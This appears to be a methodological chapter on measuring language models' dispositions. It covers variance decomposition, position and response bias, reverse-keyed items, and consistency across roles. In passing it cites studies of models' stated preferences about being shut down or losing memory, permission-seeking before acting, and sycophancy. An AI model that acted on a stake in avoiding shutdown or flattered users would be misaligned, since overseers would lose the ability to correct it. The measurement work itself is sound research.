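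### Splitting the variation

Generalizability theory, which Cronbach and colleagues set out in 1972, divides the variation in scores among its sources. For a study of several models, a simple version is:

score = overall average + model + task + prompt + (model × task) + (model × prompt) + run

The model term is where a general disposition would appear, with some models taking more risks than others whatever the task. The task and prompt terms are shifts that all the models share, so they don't change how the models rank. The model-by-task term covers differences between models that depend on the task, such as one model being bolder with investments and another with lotteries. The model-by-prompt term covers differences that depend on the wording. The run term covers chance and anything the other terms leave out.

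A tester who only wants to rank the models can leave the task and prompt terms out. Suppose the rest of the variance, scaled to add up to 100, divides as follows:

| Source | Variance |
|---|---|
| Model | 40 |
| Model × task | 30 |
| Model × prompt | 10 |
| Run | 20 |

How well one observation generalizes depends on what changes the next time the models are measured. The expected correlation between the models' scores on the two occasions is the sum of the variance components that stay the same, divided by the total variance.

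- **New run, same task and prompt:** (40 + 30 + 10) / 100 = 0.80
- **New prompt and run, same task:** (40 + 30) / 100 = 0.70
- **New task, prompt and run:** 40 / 100 = 0.40

The right figure for a claim about a general disposition is 0.40. A tester who only repeated the prompt would report 0.80, which a reader might take as evidence for that claim.

Averaging over ten tasks, each with its own prompt and one run, shrinks the 60 points of changing variance to 6, because the parts that change tend to cancel out. The generalizability coefficient, the share of variance in the average score that reflects the general disposition, is then 40 / (40 + 6), or 0.87. Two separate sets of ten tasks would rank the models in much the same order.

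Predicting what a model will do on any one task is still difficult. The expected correlation between the ten-task average and the score on a single new task is 40 / √(46 × 100) ≈ 0.59, so the average accounts for about 35 percent of the variance in models' scores on that task. Even an average over an unlimited number of tasks would account for only 40 percent, because the score on the new task still includes its own model-by-task, model-by-prompt and run variation. There could therefore be good evidence that a model is more cautious than most on average, while a prediction that it will be more cautious than most with a particular investment remains unreliable.

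What the extra runs buy depends on where the tester spends them. Here are four ways to use ten runs per model:

| Design | Calculation | Coefficient for new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 task, 1 prompt, 10 runs | 40 / (40 + 30 + 10 + 2) | 0.49 |
| 1 task, 10 prompts, 1 run each | 40 / (40 + 30 + 1 + 2) | 0.55 |
| 5 tasks, each with its own prompt, 2 runs each | 40 / (40 + 6 + 2 + 2) | 0.80 |
| 10 tasks, each with its own prompt, 1 run each | 40 / (40 + 3 + 1 + 2) | 0.87 |

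These figures apply to ranking the models. For a claim about a model's level, such as "this model takes the risky option 20 percent of the time", task and prompt shifts that affect all the models alike also count as error. Including them lowered the figure for a single rating from 0.74 to 0.67 in Kishore's simulation.

### Variance shares in real studies

Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026) measured these shares directly in *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*. They asked 12 models to think of uses for a plastic bottle, with ten prompts and 100 runs of each. They counted the ideas and used an automated system to score their originality.

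| Share of variance (percent) | Originality | Number of ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 40.9 | 51.3 |
| Prompt | 36.4 | 4.2 |
| Model × prompt | 12.1 | 10.8 |
| Run | 10.6 | 33.7 |

Chance therefore mattered three times as much for the number of ideas as for their originality, even though both scores came from the same answers. The prompt accounted for a large share of the variation in originality partly because of which prompts were chosen. Some were minor rewordings, but others told the model to take on a creative persona or avoid obvious ideas.

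The coefficients for ranking the models with new prompts exclude the prompt shift that all models share. For originality, one run of one prompt gives 0.64. Five runs of that prompt raise this to 0.74, while one run of each of five prompts raises it to 0.90. For the number of ideas, the corresponding figures are 0.54, 0.74 and 0.85. Varying the prompt helped more in both cases because it averages over both prompts and runs, while repeating one prompt leaves that prompt's influence in place.

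These coefficients don't extend to other tasks. Haase and colleagues used only one task, so the share of variance they attribute to the model includes any model-by-task variation, and some models may be good at thinking of uses for bottles in particular.

Hung (2026), in *How much of a measured AI preference is the model*, tested a larger change by varying the method of asking about preferences. Hung asked eight models about 15 outcomes, such as being shut down or losing their memory between conversations. The five methods included a choice between two outcomes, a series of rising costs and a direct request for an exchange rate. Hung repeated each five times, for a total of 11,400 scored answers. These are stated preferences, so they are closer to questionnaire answers than to observed behavior.

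The analysis tested whether a model's profile, meaning its ordering of the 15 outcomes, stayed the same when the method changed. Only 12.4 percent of the variance that distinguished one model's ordering from another's carried over between methods, while 87.6 percent was specific to the method. A small sample can produce such a split by chance, so Hung ran the same calculation on artificial data in which the method had no effect. The method-specific share stayed below 36.5 percent in 95 percent of those trials.

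Averaging all five methods gave a coefficient of 0.348, and Hung estimates that reaching 0.80 would take about 38 methods. Further repeats would have helped little, because even with no chance variation, the coefficient for one method would be only 0.124. These estimates are based on five models, because the other three, including Claude, gave too few usable answers.

When an LLM judge rates free-text answers, the judge adds another source of variation. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) analyzed safety ratings of 141 model replies by three judges. The choice of judge accounted for 43.8 percent of the uncertainty in the average rating, and disagreements between judges about particular replies added 16.7 percent. The wording of the judges' instructions by itself accounted for less than 0.5 percent, as did repeated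 runs. On MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test that needs no judge, differences between questions within the same subject category accounted for 72.2 percent, and all the prompt-related terms together accounted for 2.7 percent.

The largest source of variation was the method in the stated-preference study, the judge in the safety-rating study, and the choice of questions in the MMLU study. The share of variation due to each source in one kind of test is therefore a poor guide to planning another.

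### How many tasks, prompts and runs to buy

Messing recommends running a small pilot first that crosses the factors, so that every model gets every task in every wording. The pilot should run each combination at least twice, because with only one run the tester can't separate chance from a model's reaction to a particular wording of a particular task. The tester can then put the pilot's variances into the formula and compare designs before running the full study.

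A claim about a general disposition needs several tasks. With the variances in the worked example, six tasks with one prompt and one run each reach a coefficient of 0.80, and 14 reach 0.90. With the same variances, a single prompt for a single task cannot exceed 0.50, however many times the tester runs it. If the claim is only about one task, such as how a model handles refund requests, the money is better spent on different wordings and cases of that task.

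Each task's prompt should have its own wording where possible. If all ten tasks in the example used the same template, and each model's reaction to it stayed the same across tasks, the model-by-prompt variance would not shrink, and the coefficient would be 40 / (40 + 3 + 10 + 2) = 0.73 instead of 0.87. To estimate the effect of wording, Kishore suggests using six to ten paraphrases and having two experts check beforehand that they are equivalent.

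Repeating every call is often wasteful. On MMLU, Messing found that asking each question three times produced 1.6 to 2.4 times as much error as a planned design with the same budget. For the safety ratings, using three prompts and three judges without repeats cut the standard error by 49 percent, at nine times the cost of the simplest design. Using five prompts and eight repeats cut it by only another 5 percent, at 120 times the cost of the simplest design.

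Extra runs make more sense when new tasks are expensive to write. If each task has its own prompt, the most efficient number of runs per task is:

runs per task = √[(run variance / (model-by-task + model-by-prompt variance)) × (cost of a new task / cost of a run)]

In the worked example, the variance ratio is 20/40, or 0.5. If writing a task costs as much as 50 runs, the best number of runs per task is √(0.5 × 50) = 5. If writing a task costs only as much as two runs, the best number is √(0.5 × 2) = 1.

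Detecting rare behavior also takes many runs. Even a model that misbehaves 45 percent of the time has about a 5 percent chance of behaving well on five independent runs in a row. After 100 clean runs, a tester can rule out rates above about 3 percent with 95 percent confidence, but only for that prompt. Ruling out a rate of one in 10,000 with the same confidence would take about 30,000 clean runs.

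Adding tasks or runs doesn't make up for having very few models. Kishore's simulation used three models, and the estimated variance between their average ratings was 0.077, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.020 to 4.136. Because the number of usable models is limited, Kishore advises researchers to report such intervals or restrict their claims to the models they tested.

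## Changing the wording and the answer format

To find out whether a model is responding to a question or to the way the prompt presents it, a tester keeps the question's meaning the same and changes the wording, the option labels, the order of the options or the direction of the scale. Repeating the same prompt can't show which one the model is responding to. If the answer reflects a disposition, its meaning should stay the same through all of these changes.

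### Labels and positions

In *Labels, Sources and Routes*, Satla and Nagaraj (2026) asked models to choose among meaningless labels such as ZK, MP, RV and QT, and varied their order. One Cohere model chose RV in 47 of 48 usable answers, regardless of its position. Grok 3 chose the first option all 50 times, whatever its label.

Changing the labels but not the order shows whether a model favors a label, and changing the order while each option keeps its label shows whether it favors a position. When the labels always run A, B from the top, swapping the contents of A and B exposes both habits. Subtracting the same correction for position from every model's results wouldn't work, because models don't all favor the same position. In 711 comparisons, Satla and Nagaraj found 266 in which a model chose the first option more often than expected and 211 in which it chose that option less often. *GYROval*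 (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, reports that telling a model the options are in random order doesn't remove the bias either, and recommends rotating the options.

Some answers would change even if the prompt stayed the same, so a tester also needs to repeat the exact prompt for comparison. Satla and Nagaraj gave 41 model versions 60 reasoning questions and counted how many more answers changed after relabeling or reordering than after an exact repeat.

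| Versions | Extra changes after relabeling (points) | Extra changes after reordering (points) |
|---|---|---|
| First 18, temperature zero | 6.7 | 8.2 |
| Another 10, temperature zero | 11.8 | 16.6 |
| Another 13, temperature not set | 0.7 | 0.6 |

Labels and order barely affect some models in the table, at least when most of the questions have a right answer. The groups contain different models, so we can't tell from the table whether temperature caused the difference between them.

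The average can also stay the same when individual answers change. GPT-4o got 39 of 50 questions right both before and after relabeling, but 11 of its answers changed, including five that went from right to wrong and five that went from wrong to right. Only four answers changed when the original questions were repeated exactly.

### Separating a trait from a response bias

Questionnaires have a similar problem. Someone who tends to agree with any statement will look anxious if all the items are like "I worry about things". Psychologists therefore add reverse-keyed items, such as "I keep my cool", on which agreement indicates less of the trait. An anxious person should agree with the first item and disagree with the second, while someone with a response bias, a lean toward one end of the answer scale regardless of an item's content, will answer both in the same direction.

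Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, applied this reasoning to language models. They describe each answer as

x = m + k(θ − m) + b + error

Here x is the answer, m is the midpoint of the scale, θ (theta) is the trait and b is the response bias. The sign k is +1 for a forward item and −1 for a reverse-keyed one. Averaging over many items makes the error small, which leaves:

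- forward mean: F = m + (θ − m) + b = θ + b
- reverse mean: G = m − (θ − m) + b = 2m − θ + b

The bias raises both means, while the trait raises one and lowers the other. Subtracting the means therefore cancels the bias, and adding them cancels the trait:

- θ = m + (F − G) / 2
- b = (F + G) / 2 − m

Suppose a model's answers on a 1 to 5 scale average 4.0 on the forward items about anxiety and 3.6 on the reverse ones. The midpoint is 3, so the trait score is 3 + (4.0 − 3.6) / 2 = 3.2, and the bias is (4.0 + 3.6) / 2 − 3 = 0.8. The model is close to neutral on anxiety but leans strongly toward high numbers. A tester who used only the forward items would report 4.0 and call the model anxious, while one who used only the reverse items would flip the scale, report 6 − 3.6 = 2.4 and call it calm.

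A model that answers 5 to everything gets a trait estimate of 3 and a bias estimate of 2. Its answers contain no information about anxiety, so the 3 doesn't mean the model is moderately anxious.

The same algebra shows what makes models differ from one another. If they differ mainly in bias, those with high forward means will also have high reverse means, and the correlation between the two will be positive. If they differ mainly in the trait, it will be negative. When trait and bias are independent and the error is negligible, the correlation r is

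r = (V_bias − V_trait) / (V_bias + V_trait)

where each V is a variance between models. The share of the variance that comes from bias is then (1 + r) / 2. A correlation of −1 means that the differences are all trait, 0 means an equal split, and +1 means that they are all bias.

### Results from 56 models

Meyer and colleagues tested 46 open-weight models and 10 proprietary ones, including Claude and GPT-5.4 models. They used 29 instruments, each a scale or task meant to measure one trait. Five came from a 300-item Big Five questionnaire, which 20,993 people had also answered. The other 24 measured risk preference through questionnaires and behavioral tasks, which 1,507 people had completed. They presented each item to the models in a new conversation, at temperature zero.

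On the Big Five, forward and reverse means correlated at −0.69 to −0.82 in people and +0.61 to +0.81 in models. By the formula above, response bias accounted for 9 to 16 percent of the variance between people and 81 to 90 percent of the variance between models. These shares describe differences between models, not how much of any single answer is bias.

Response bias can also make a poor instrument look reliable, because researchers often judge a questionnaire by how strongly its items correlate. On instruments with few or no reverse-keyed items, the models' answers to different items correlated at 0.61 on average, and Cronbach's alpha, a standard index of reliability with a maximum of 1, reached 0.85 to 0.96. On balanced instruments, the average correlation fell to about zero. Across the 29 instruments, the share of reverse-keyed items correlated at −0.95 with this apparent reliability,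 compared with −0.41 in people.

To see why the reliability drops, suppose models differ only in bias, and any two of ten forward-keyed items correlate at 0.61. The tester replaces five of them with reverse-keyed items and, as is standard, flips the scores on those five so that a high score always means more of the trait. Flipping the scores also flips the bias on those items. The 20 pairs keyed in the same direction still correlate at +0.61, but the 25 mixed pairs correlate at −0.61. The average correlation is then about −0.07, so the apparent reliability disappears even though the models' habits haven't changed.

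The sample contains many small, weak models, but they don't seem to account for all of the bias. Half of the models had 7.5 billion parameters or fewer, and five gave the same answer to every Big Five item. Without those five, the correlations between forward and reverse means were still +0.55 to +0.74. Among the open-weight models, larger ones were only slightly less biased, and the trend wasn't statistically significant for any of the five traits.

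The proprietary models were less biased. Their typical bias matched the median person's on agreeableness and conscientiousness but was about twice as large on openness and extraversion. Their forward and reverse means were still positively correlated, but less strongly, and ten models are too few for a separate estimate. The 81 to 90 percent estimate comes from a sample of mostly small open-weight models, so it may well be too high for a comparison of two leading commercial models.

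The link between reverse-keyed items and apparent reliability held in all ten combinations of prompting methods that Meyer and colleagues tried, with correlations from −0.83 to −0.95. Some combinations reversed the order of the answer options on every item, but this can't separate trait from bias because the bias still pushes every item in the same direction. Reversing the order on only half the items might separate them, and would be easier than writing new items, but Meyer and colleagues haven't tested it. They also checked whether models were misreading negatives such as "not", which are common in reverse-keyed items. Leaving out the reverse-keyed items with negatives hardly changed the Big Five correlations.

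Some models leaned toward the high end of the scale and others toward the low end, so the bias isn't simply a habit of agreeing. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (Braun, 2025) had tested five models for such a habit, using questions about legal texts. Braun concluded that the models lean toward "no" in English, whether "no" means agreement or disagreement, but found no clear pattern in German or Polish.

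But Braun's English counts don't support that conclusion. The study asked each question in several forms, including "Do you agree that…?" and "Do you disagree that…?", which work like a forward and a reverse item. A model with no lean toward "yes" or "no" should answer "yes" to 50 percent of the two forms combined. Four of the models answered "yes" 60 to 65 percent of the time, and GPT-4o did so 49 percent of the time. Braun reached a different conclusion by comparing the number of "no" answers to the "disagree" form with the number of times the model chose the second option in a neutral version of the question. "No, I don't disagree" supports the first option, so the comparison should have been with that one. The four models' higher rates may come from a lean toward "yes" or from errors in interpreting "disagree".

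### Swapping the options in a task

Swapping the labels of the safe and risky options in a behavioral task serves the same purpose as reverse-keying items in a questionnaire. Suppose A is the safe option in one version of a lottery question and B is the safe option in the other. A model biased toward risk will choose B in the first version and A in the second, while a model biased toward the letter B will choose B in both. If a model takes the risky option 80 percent of the time when it is B and 30 percent of the time when it is A, its corrected rate of risk-taking is the average, 55 percent. Its bias toward B is half the difference, 25 points.

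Meyer and colleagues found that behavioral tasks were affected as well. On one balanced task, Cronbach's alpha fell to −0.52, and the models' bias was larger on the risk instruments as a whole than on the personality scales. Only three of the 29 instruments were behavioral tasks, though, so there is less evidence on tasks than on questionnaires. In one of the three, the position of the risky option also depended on whether the gamble involved gains or losses. A model that takes more risks to avoid a loss than to make a gain could therefore appear to favor a position. These results are a good reason to swap the options in every task, but they don't rule out measuring risk preference with a task whose options are swapped.

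In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) asked 12 models to choose between investment portfolios, each described by its expected return and standard deviation (a measure of risk). They showed each pair twice, with the labels swapped the second time, and used half the difference between the two results to cancel any bias toward a label or position. After this correction, all 12 models were still risk averse.

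For seven open-weight models, they also measured how often position decided the choice, meaning that a model picked the same slot in both versions.

| Type of choice | Share decided by position |
|---|---|
| One portfolio has a higher return and less risk | 0% |
| A higher return comes with more risk | 14% |
| The model values both portfolios about equally | 42% |

Position therefore mattered most where the model had little preference between the options. Testers need close choices to measure how much risk a model will accept, but the layout easily sways the answers to those questions. Questions with an obvious answer are robust to layout but can't be used to measure risk tolerance. Asking models to reason before answering didn't solve the problem. The estimated position bias grew in three of the four models tested this way and changed direction in the fourth.

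Buchanan and Foster also reworded the prompt. One version put the same figures in a compact table, and another used more neutral phrasing, such as "select" instead of "choose". The table below gives their estimates of risk aversion for the seven open-weight models, multiplied by 1,000. A model with an estimate of about 3.3 would be indifferent between a 10 percent return with a standard deviation of 30 percent and a 14 percent return with a standard deviation of 45 percent, and a model with a higher estimate would choose the first, safer portfolio.

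| Model | Original | Compact | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 3.1 | 3.3 | 3.6 |
| Qwen 3 14B | 3.3 | 3.9 | 2.1 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 4.5 | 4.4 | 5.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 4.8 | 5.0 | 3.2 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 7.9 | 6.5 | 5.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.1 | 0.2 | 5.8 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 11.4 | 4.3 | 4.3 |

Every estimate is above zero, so the finding that these models are risk averse holds across the wordings. The ranking of models by risk aversion is much less stable. Its rank correlation is 0.14 between the original and compact versions, 0.57 between the original and neutral versions, and −0.04 between the compact and neutral versions. Much of the change in ranking comes from Llama 3.1 8B, whose choices depended only weakly on the portfolios' figures. Without it, the correlations are 0.66, 0.49 and 0.54. Seven models are too few to estimate these correlations precisely, but the ranking in one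 wording is clearly a poor guide to the ranking in another. Rewording can also change how models act in social dilemmas.

### Whether the models have traits at all

In their summary, Meyer and colleagues call the models' apparent profiles "artifacts of the instrument used to measure them". Their data support a narrower claim, that these instruments, scored in the usual way, don't reveal how models differ in personality or risk preference. The data don't show that models have no lasting dispositions, and Meyer and colleagues warn against that conclusion.

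The questionnaires may be at fault, because they were written for people and an item such as "I like to go to parties" has no clear meaning for a language model. Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026), in *Personality Without Persons?*, assessed whether the items in five Big Five questionnaires suit language models. The original items did not, but items adapted for models could. Better items may still not be enough. When the researchers gave the best questionnaire to 244 models, differences between models accounted for only 3 percent of the variance in scores, and four of the five traits were so highly correlated (0.92 or more) that they were effectively one trait.

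The 3 percent could also mean that the models are alike. Comparisons of base models with their instruction-tuned versions suggested that instruction tuning shifts scores toward socially desirable traits. If developers push all their models in the same direction, the models could share a real tendency that comparing them would not detect.

Testing at temperature zero is another limitation, since it turns a slight preference into a fixed answer. Meyer and colleagues think sampling would be unlikely to remove effects this large. *Machine individuality* (Kriegmair and Wulff, 2026) did use sampling and found differences between models that response bias can't explain. Ten models rated more than 100,000 words on 14 scales, such as how exciting or moral each word is, and gave each rating five times at a temperature of 1. The analysis removed the judgments that all the models shared and each model's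 general lean toward high or low numbers. On average, 16.9 percent of the variance came from particular models' reactions to particular words. A model's unusual ratings on one scale were also easier to predict from its own unusual ratings on the other scales than from those of other models.

So models do differ in how they respond to content. But this 16.9 percent is a model-by-item term, similar to the model-by-task term in generalizability theory, and doesn't measure a general disposition. A model that rates "knife" as unusually exciting isn't necessarily bold. Kriegmair and Wulff leave open whether these differences predict what models do.

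Response bias can itself be a lasting tendency. Meyer and colleagues found that each model's bias was fairly stable within a questionnaire but less so between questionnaires and tasks. This stability may partly explain why classifiers in a study by Shao and colleagues could tell nine models apart by their questionnaire answers. Shao and colleagues concluded that such profiles are "neither arbitrary prompt artefacts nor prompt invariant". Meyer and colleagues' results don't rule out that a particular survey predicts behavior, as some risk surveys do for the advice models give.

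### Consistency from seeing earlier answers

Most of these experiments ask each question in a new conversation. *CAPE* (Sandhan, Cheng et al., 2025) tested whether models answer more consistently when they can see their earlier answers. Seven models, all now several generations old, answered 120 Big Five items with and without their earlier answers in view. For each kind of change, the researchers ran three versions of the questionnaire and calculated the percentage of items on which a model's score was the same in all three. The table gives that percentage for three of the models, first without the earlier answers and then with them.

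| What changed | GPT-4-Turbo | Llama-3.3-70B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (exact repeat) | 84.2 → 92.5 | 99.2 → 100 | 100 → 100 |
| Order of the options | 45.0 → 90.8 | 32.5 → 35.8 | 8.3 → 25.8 |
| Wording of the options | 69.2 → 92.5 | 49.2 → 83.3 | 39.2 → 45.8 |
| Wording of the items | 54.2 → 85.0 | 46.7 → 73.3 | 55.0 → 50.8 |
| Instructions | 52.5 → 32.5 | 13.3 → 76.7 | 39.2 → 16.7 |

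Seeing earlier answers usually made models more consistent, sometimes much more. Without them, Llama-3.1-8B gave identical answers on every exact repeat at temperature zero, but only 8.3 percent of its scores stayed the same when the options changed order.

The improvement could come from a trait that the conversation brings out, or the model could be copying its own earlier answers. To find out which, Sandhan and colleagues falsified the history so that the model appeared to have answered every previous item with option (c), "neither accurate nor inaccurate". The models normally chose (c) two or three times in 120 items. With the false history, GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4-Turbo chose it 30 to 35 times, while Gemini-1.5-Flash and Llama-3.1-8B switched to it completely.

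Copying is enough to explain how Gemini-1.5-Flash and Llama-3.1-8B answered. Their profiles also changed when the researchers reordered the questions, as one would expect if later answers depend on earlier ones. The GPT models' partial resistance shows only that something besides the history affected their answers. Sandhan and colleagues take it as a sign of an intrinsic personality, but it could also come from a response bias or a preference for socially desirable answers. The two GPT models' personality profiles also shifted the most between the two settings, so each model had two different profiles, and greater consistency doesn't show which of them, if either, describes the model elsewhere.

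Copying might also explain why other studies got different results. In *LLMs and Personalities*, Tommaso, Hegazy and colleagues (2024) found that including the conversation history made answers more variable, and Tosato and colleagues later found this in smaller models but not in larger ones. Sandhan and colleagues kept the questions in the same order in their main test, so a model that copied its early answers would tend to give the same later answers each time. When researchers shuffle the questions, as Tosato and colleagues did, the early answers differ from run to run, and copying would spread those differences through the rest of the questionnaire.

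A false history with reverse-keyed items could show whether a model is copying the earlier answer option or the character those answers suggest. Suppose the history shows a model answering "very accurate" to a series of statements about being outgoing, and the next item is "I prefer to be alone". A model that copies the option will answer "very accurate" again, while one that continues the character will answer "very inaccurate". Answering "very inaccurate" still wouldn't show that the model was outgoing to begin with, because the tester wrote the history. Showing that would require the same tendency to appear in separate conversations that share no earlier answers.

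## Changing the model's role and situation

A model may choose the safe option when asked what it would do, then recommend the risky one to a user. A tester therefore has to compare how the model behaves when it decides for itself, advises someone and carries out a task. The model's situation can also change with the earlier conversation, an event described in the prompt or the purpose of the exchange.

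### Steady and mirroring traits

The early studies kept the model's role the same and changed the text before the question. The GPT-3.5 model text-davinci-003 agreed more often with statements of duty-based ethics when a short first-person story appeared earlier in the conversation, while the older text-davinci-001 agreed less often. In a 2024 study by Kovač and colleagues, unrelated conversation topics also reordered some models' expressed values. Both results are based on the models' self-reports.

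Ward and colleagues called a trait "stationary" if its scores have the same distribution from one stretch of a conversation to the next, and "reflective" if its expected score in each stretch equals its score in the preceding one. Suppose 3 of a model's last 10 answers were truthful. About 8 of the next 10 will be truthful if the model's truthfulness is stationary at 80 percent, but only about 3 if it is reflective.

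To test this, Ward and colleagues filled the first part of a conversation with answers they had selected, then scored the model's own choices between ready-made replies, which is closer to behavior than a questionnaire is. GPT-4 chose harmful replies at about the same rate whatever came before, while davinci, an older model, mirrored the earlier answers. In the truthfulness test, ten question-and-answer pairs with many false answers hardly changed GPT-4's average but made its scores more variable, and longer untruthful histories lowered the average. The other models' averages stayed steady. Ward and colleagues suspect that only GPT-4 was capable enough to pick up the pattern, in which case the other models were steady because of limited ability, not a stronger tendency to be truthful.

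Later studies changed what the model was supposed to be doing, and some of them scored choices or joint decisions instead of questionnaire answers.

### Twenty behaviors in four roles

The largest comparison of roles is *Your LLM, Your Style* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, August 2026). It used a situational judgment test, in which the tester describes a realistic scenario and scores the action that the model chooses or advises. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the 3,200 scenarios, which covered 20 behaviors taken from questionnaires on conscientiousness, risk-taking, compliance, honesty and humility, and impulsiveness. Each scenario offered two options, each with a reason for preferring it. The researchers revised or removed scenarios in which an option didn't express the intended behavior.

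Every behavior had 40 scenarios in each of four roles. The table shows one orderliness scenario per role and how often Llama-3.1-8B chose the orderly option across all 40 scenarios in that role.

| Role | Example of the two options | Orderly choices |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding for itself | Leave the spice jars jumbled, or sort and alphabetize them | 75.0% |
| Everyday advice | Shop without a list, or keep a running list | 87.5% |
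| Advice on a task | Leave 200 recipes where they are, or move them into one app with tags | 97.5% |
| Carrying out a task | Keep meeting notes in their original order, or sort them into sections | 65.0% |

A model's 20 percentages in one role make up its behavioral profile for that role. To check whether the profiles were repeatable, Liu and colleagues randomly split each set of 40 scenarios in half and correlated the profiles from the two halves. The average correlation was 0.933, or 0.963 after a standard correction for each half having fewer scenarios than the full set.

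They then correlated each model's profiles across roles. The average correlation was 0.76, and individual correlations ranged from 0.37 to 0.97. Noise explains little of why the average is below 1, because dividing 0.76 by the reliability of 0.963 raises it only to 0.79. The two advice roles were the most alike (0.89), while the roles of deciding on a task and carrying it out were less alike (0.63). On a typical behavior, a model's highest and lowest scores in the four roles were 23.4 percentage points apart.

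Part of that spread is due to chance, because each role had its own scenarios. For a model that chooses an option 79 percent of the time, a score based on 40 scenarios has a standard error of about 6.4 points, and the highest and lowest of four such scores will typically differ by about 13 points even if the role has no effect. Because variances add, this chance variation has to be subtracted as a variance, which would still leave a spread of about 19 points.

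### Shared and distinctive profiles

Liu and colleagues describe the profiles as stable and "model-specific". The correlation of 0.76 doesn't support "model-specific", because a profile that all the models share would also correlate across roles.

The remedy is to subtract the average model's profile in each role before calculating the correlation. This leaves the model's distinctive profile, which shows where it scores higher or lower than average. In this invented example, the average profile of a large group of models happens to be the same in both roles.

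| Behavior | Average model | A, deciding | A, advising | B, deciding | B, advising |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps things orderly | 85 | 90 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Works hard | 75 | 70 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Takes financial risks | 25 | 30 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Gives in to pressure | 15 | 10 | 20 | 20 | 20 |

The raw profiles correlate across the two roles at 0.95 for model A and 1.00 for model B, so both models look very consistent. Subtracting the average gives:

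- **A, deciding:** +5, −5, +5, −5
- **A, advising:** −5, +5, −5, +5
- **B, deciding and advising:** −5, +5, −5, +5

The distinctive profiles correlate at −1 for A and +1 for B. Everything that set A apart when it made decisions reversed when it gave advice, but this reversal is not visible in the raw correlation of 0.95.

Liu and colleagues correlated the raw scores without subtracting the average profile, so the 0.76 shows only that a model's profile keeps much of its shape from role to role. How much of that shape is specific to the model is unknown. A simple check would be to correlate one model's profile as a decider with another model's profile as an adviser. If those correlations also averaged about 0.76, the profiles would contain little that is specific to each model.

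Much of how a model responds to different situations may be shared with other models. *DelegationBench* (2026), which tests whether models ask for permission before acting, compared ten models' most common decisions across its scenarios. Their agreement was 0.635, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

Distinctive profiles are harder to measure because the differences are smaller. A five-point gap on one behavior is smaller than the standard error of a score from 40 scenarios, so a tester needs many behaviors or more scenarios for each. The average also depends on which models are in the group. Liu and colleagues refer to nine models in this analysis but list ten, two of which are versions of Llama-3.1-8B with extra training on medical data. Three closely related models out of ten would pull the average toward their own profile and make them look less distinctive than they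 are.

### The careful option was always B

In every scenario, option A was the looser or riskier one and option B was the more careful, orderly or honest one. Liu and colleagues scored seven of the behaviors by how often a model chose B and the other 13 by how often it chose A. Seven of the models chose B between 74 and 83 percent of the time, with an average of 79 percent. They may have chosen it because it was the more careful option, because it was labeled B, because it came second, or for some combination of these reasons.

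Favoring answer B could produce high correlations by itself. A model that ignored the scenarios and picked B at random 79 percent of the time would score about 79 on seven behaviors and about 21 on the other 13, whatever its role. With 40 scenarios per score, its profiles in two roles would correlate at about 0.95, and its profiles from two random halves of the scenarios within one role would correlate at about 0.90.

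The observed split-half correlation of 0.933 is therefore only slightly higher than a model would get if it ignored the scenarios, so it can't show that the models have 20 separate tendencies. But the observed correlation across roles is well below 0.95, so the models' choices did depend on the role or on the scenarios that came with it.

Subtracting the average profile would remove a bias toward option B that all the models share, but not a bias specific to one model. A model that chose B more often than most would score above average on the same seven behaviors and below average on the other 13 in every role, which would look like a stable, distinctive profile. Swapping the options in half of the scenarios would correct for both kinds of bias.

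Another experiment by Liu and colleagues suggests that the letters aren't the whole explanation. For each behavior, they computed a direction in a model's internal numbers, much as Vennemeyer and colleagues did for sycophancy. They derived the directions from written reasons for acting one way or the other, in separate scenarios without lettered options. Adding or subtracting these directions moved the share of A choices to as low as 9.6 percent and as high as 82.7 percent, averaged over seven models. In Llama-3.1-8B, random directions of the same size had little effect.

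The directions came from scenarios in which the model decided for itself, but they also worked in the other three roles. They shifted choices by 79.6 points when the model was deciding, by 71.6 and 73.8 points in the two advice roles, and by 67.4 points when it was carrying out a task. However, each direction may not be specific to one behavior. In Llama-3.1-8B, a behavior's own direction shifted choices by 77.9 points on average, while nearly perpendicular directions for other behaviors still shifted them by 42.8 points. The experiment also does not show whether a model at its default settings keeps the same tendency from role to role.

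### Separating the role from everything else

When Liu and colleagues changed the role, they also changed the subject matter. The spice jars are a household problem, while the meeting notes come from a software failure. A model might treat the two differently even in the same role, so the correlation of 0.63 between deciding and carrying out a task may partly reflect the change in subject matter. A cleaner test would use the same dilemma for every role.

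Giving advice also brings in another person's wishes. *Advising or Convincing?* (2026) describes a way to separate these from the model's own position. The tester first makes the model pick a side in a dilemma with no right answer, then has it advise a user who leans one way. Comparing paired responses shows how far the advice moves with the user's position and how far with the model's. The study calls the two extremes "conviction", where the model pushes its own choice whatever the user thinks, and "compliance", where it adopts the user's view. A model that decides cautiously but encourages a bold user may therefore be agreeing with the user, a kind of sycophancy, rather than becoming bolder itself.

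The task role is also limited because it measures what a model says it will do. The prompt asked the model to name option A or B, explain the choice and then complete the task, but the score came only from the letter. A model could say it would sort the notes into sections and then sort them badly or not at all. The scores are still closer to behavior than questionnaire scores are, and they differed from the same models' questionnaire scores by 22.7 points on average.

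Testers can also let the model act. *DelegationBench* presents the same 48 scenarios once as questions and once as live tasks with tools. This controls for the scenario, but the two settings still differ in whether the model sees a proposed action, in the answer format and in whether it has to write the command itself. Any of these could change how often it asks for permission. *Measuring Cross-Task Behavioral Consistency in Language Model Agents* (2026) analyzes records of six systems working on software tasks. Their consistency within a task could differ from their consistency across tasks, so a system that behaves the same way each time on one task won't necessarily work the same way on the next.

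### Questionnaires after imagined events

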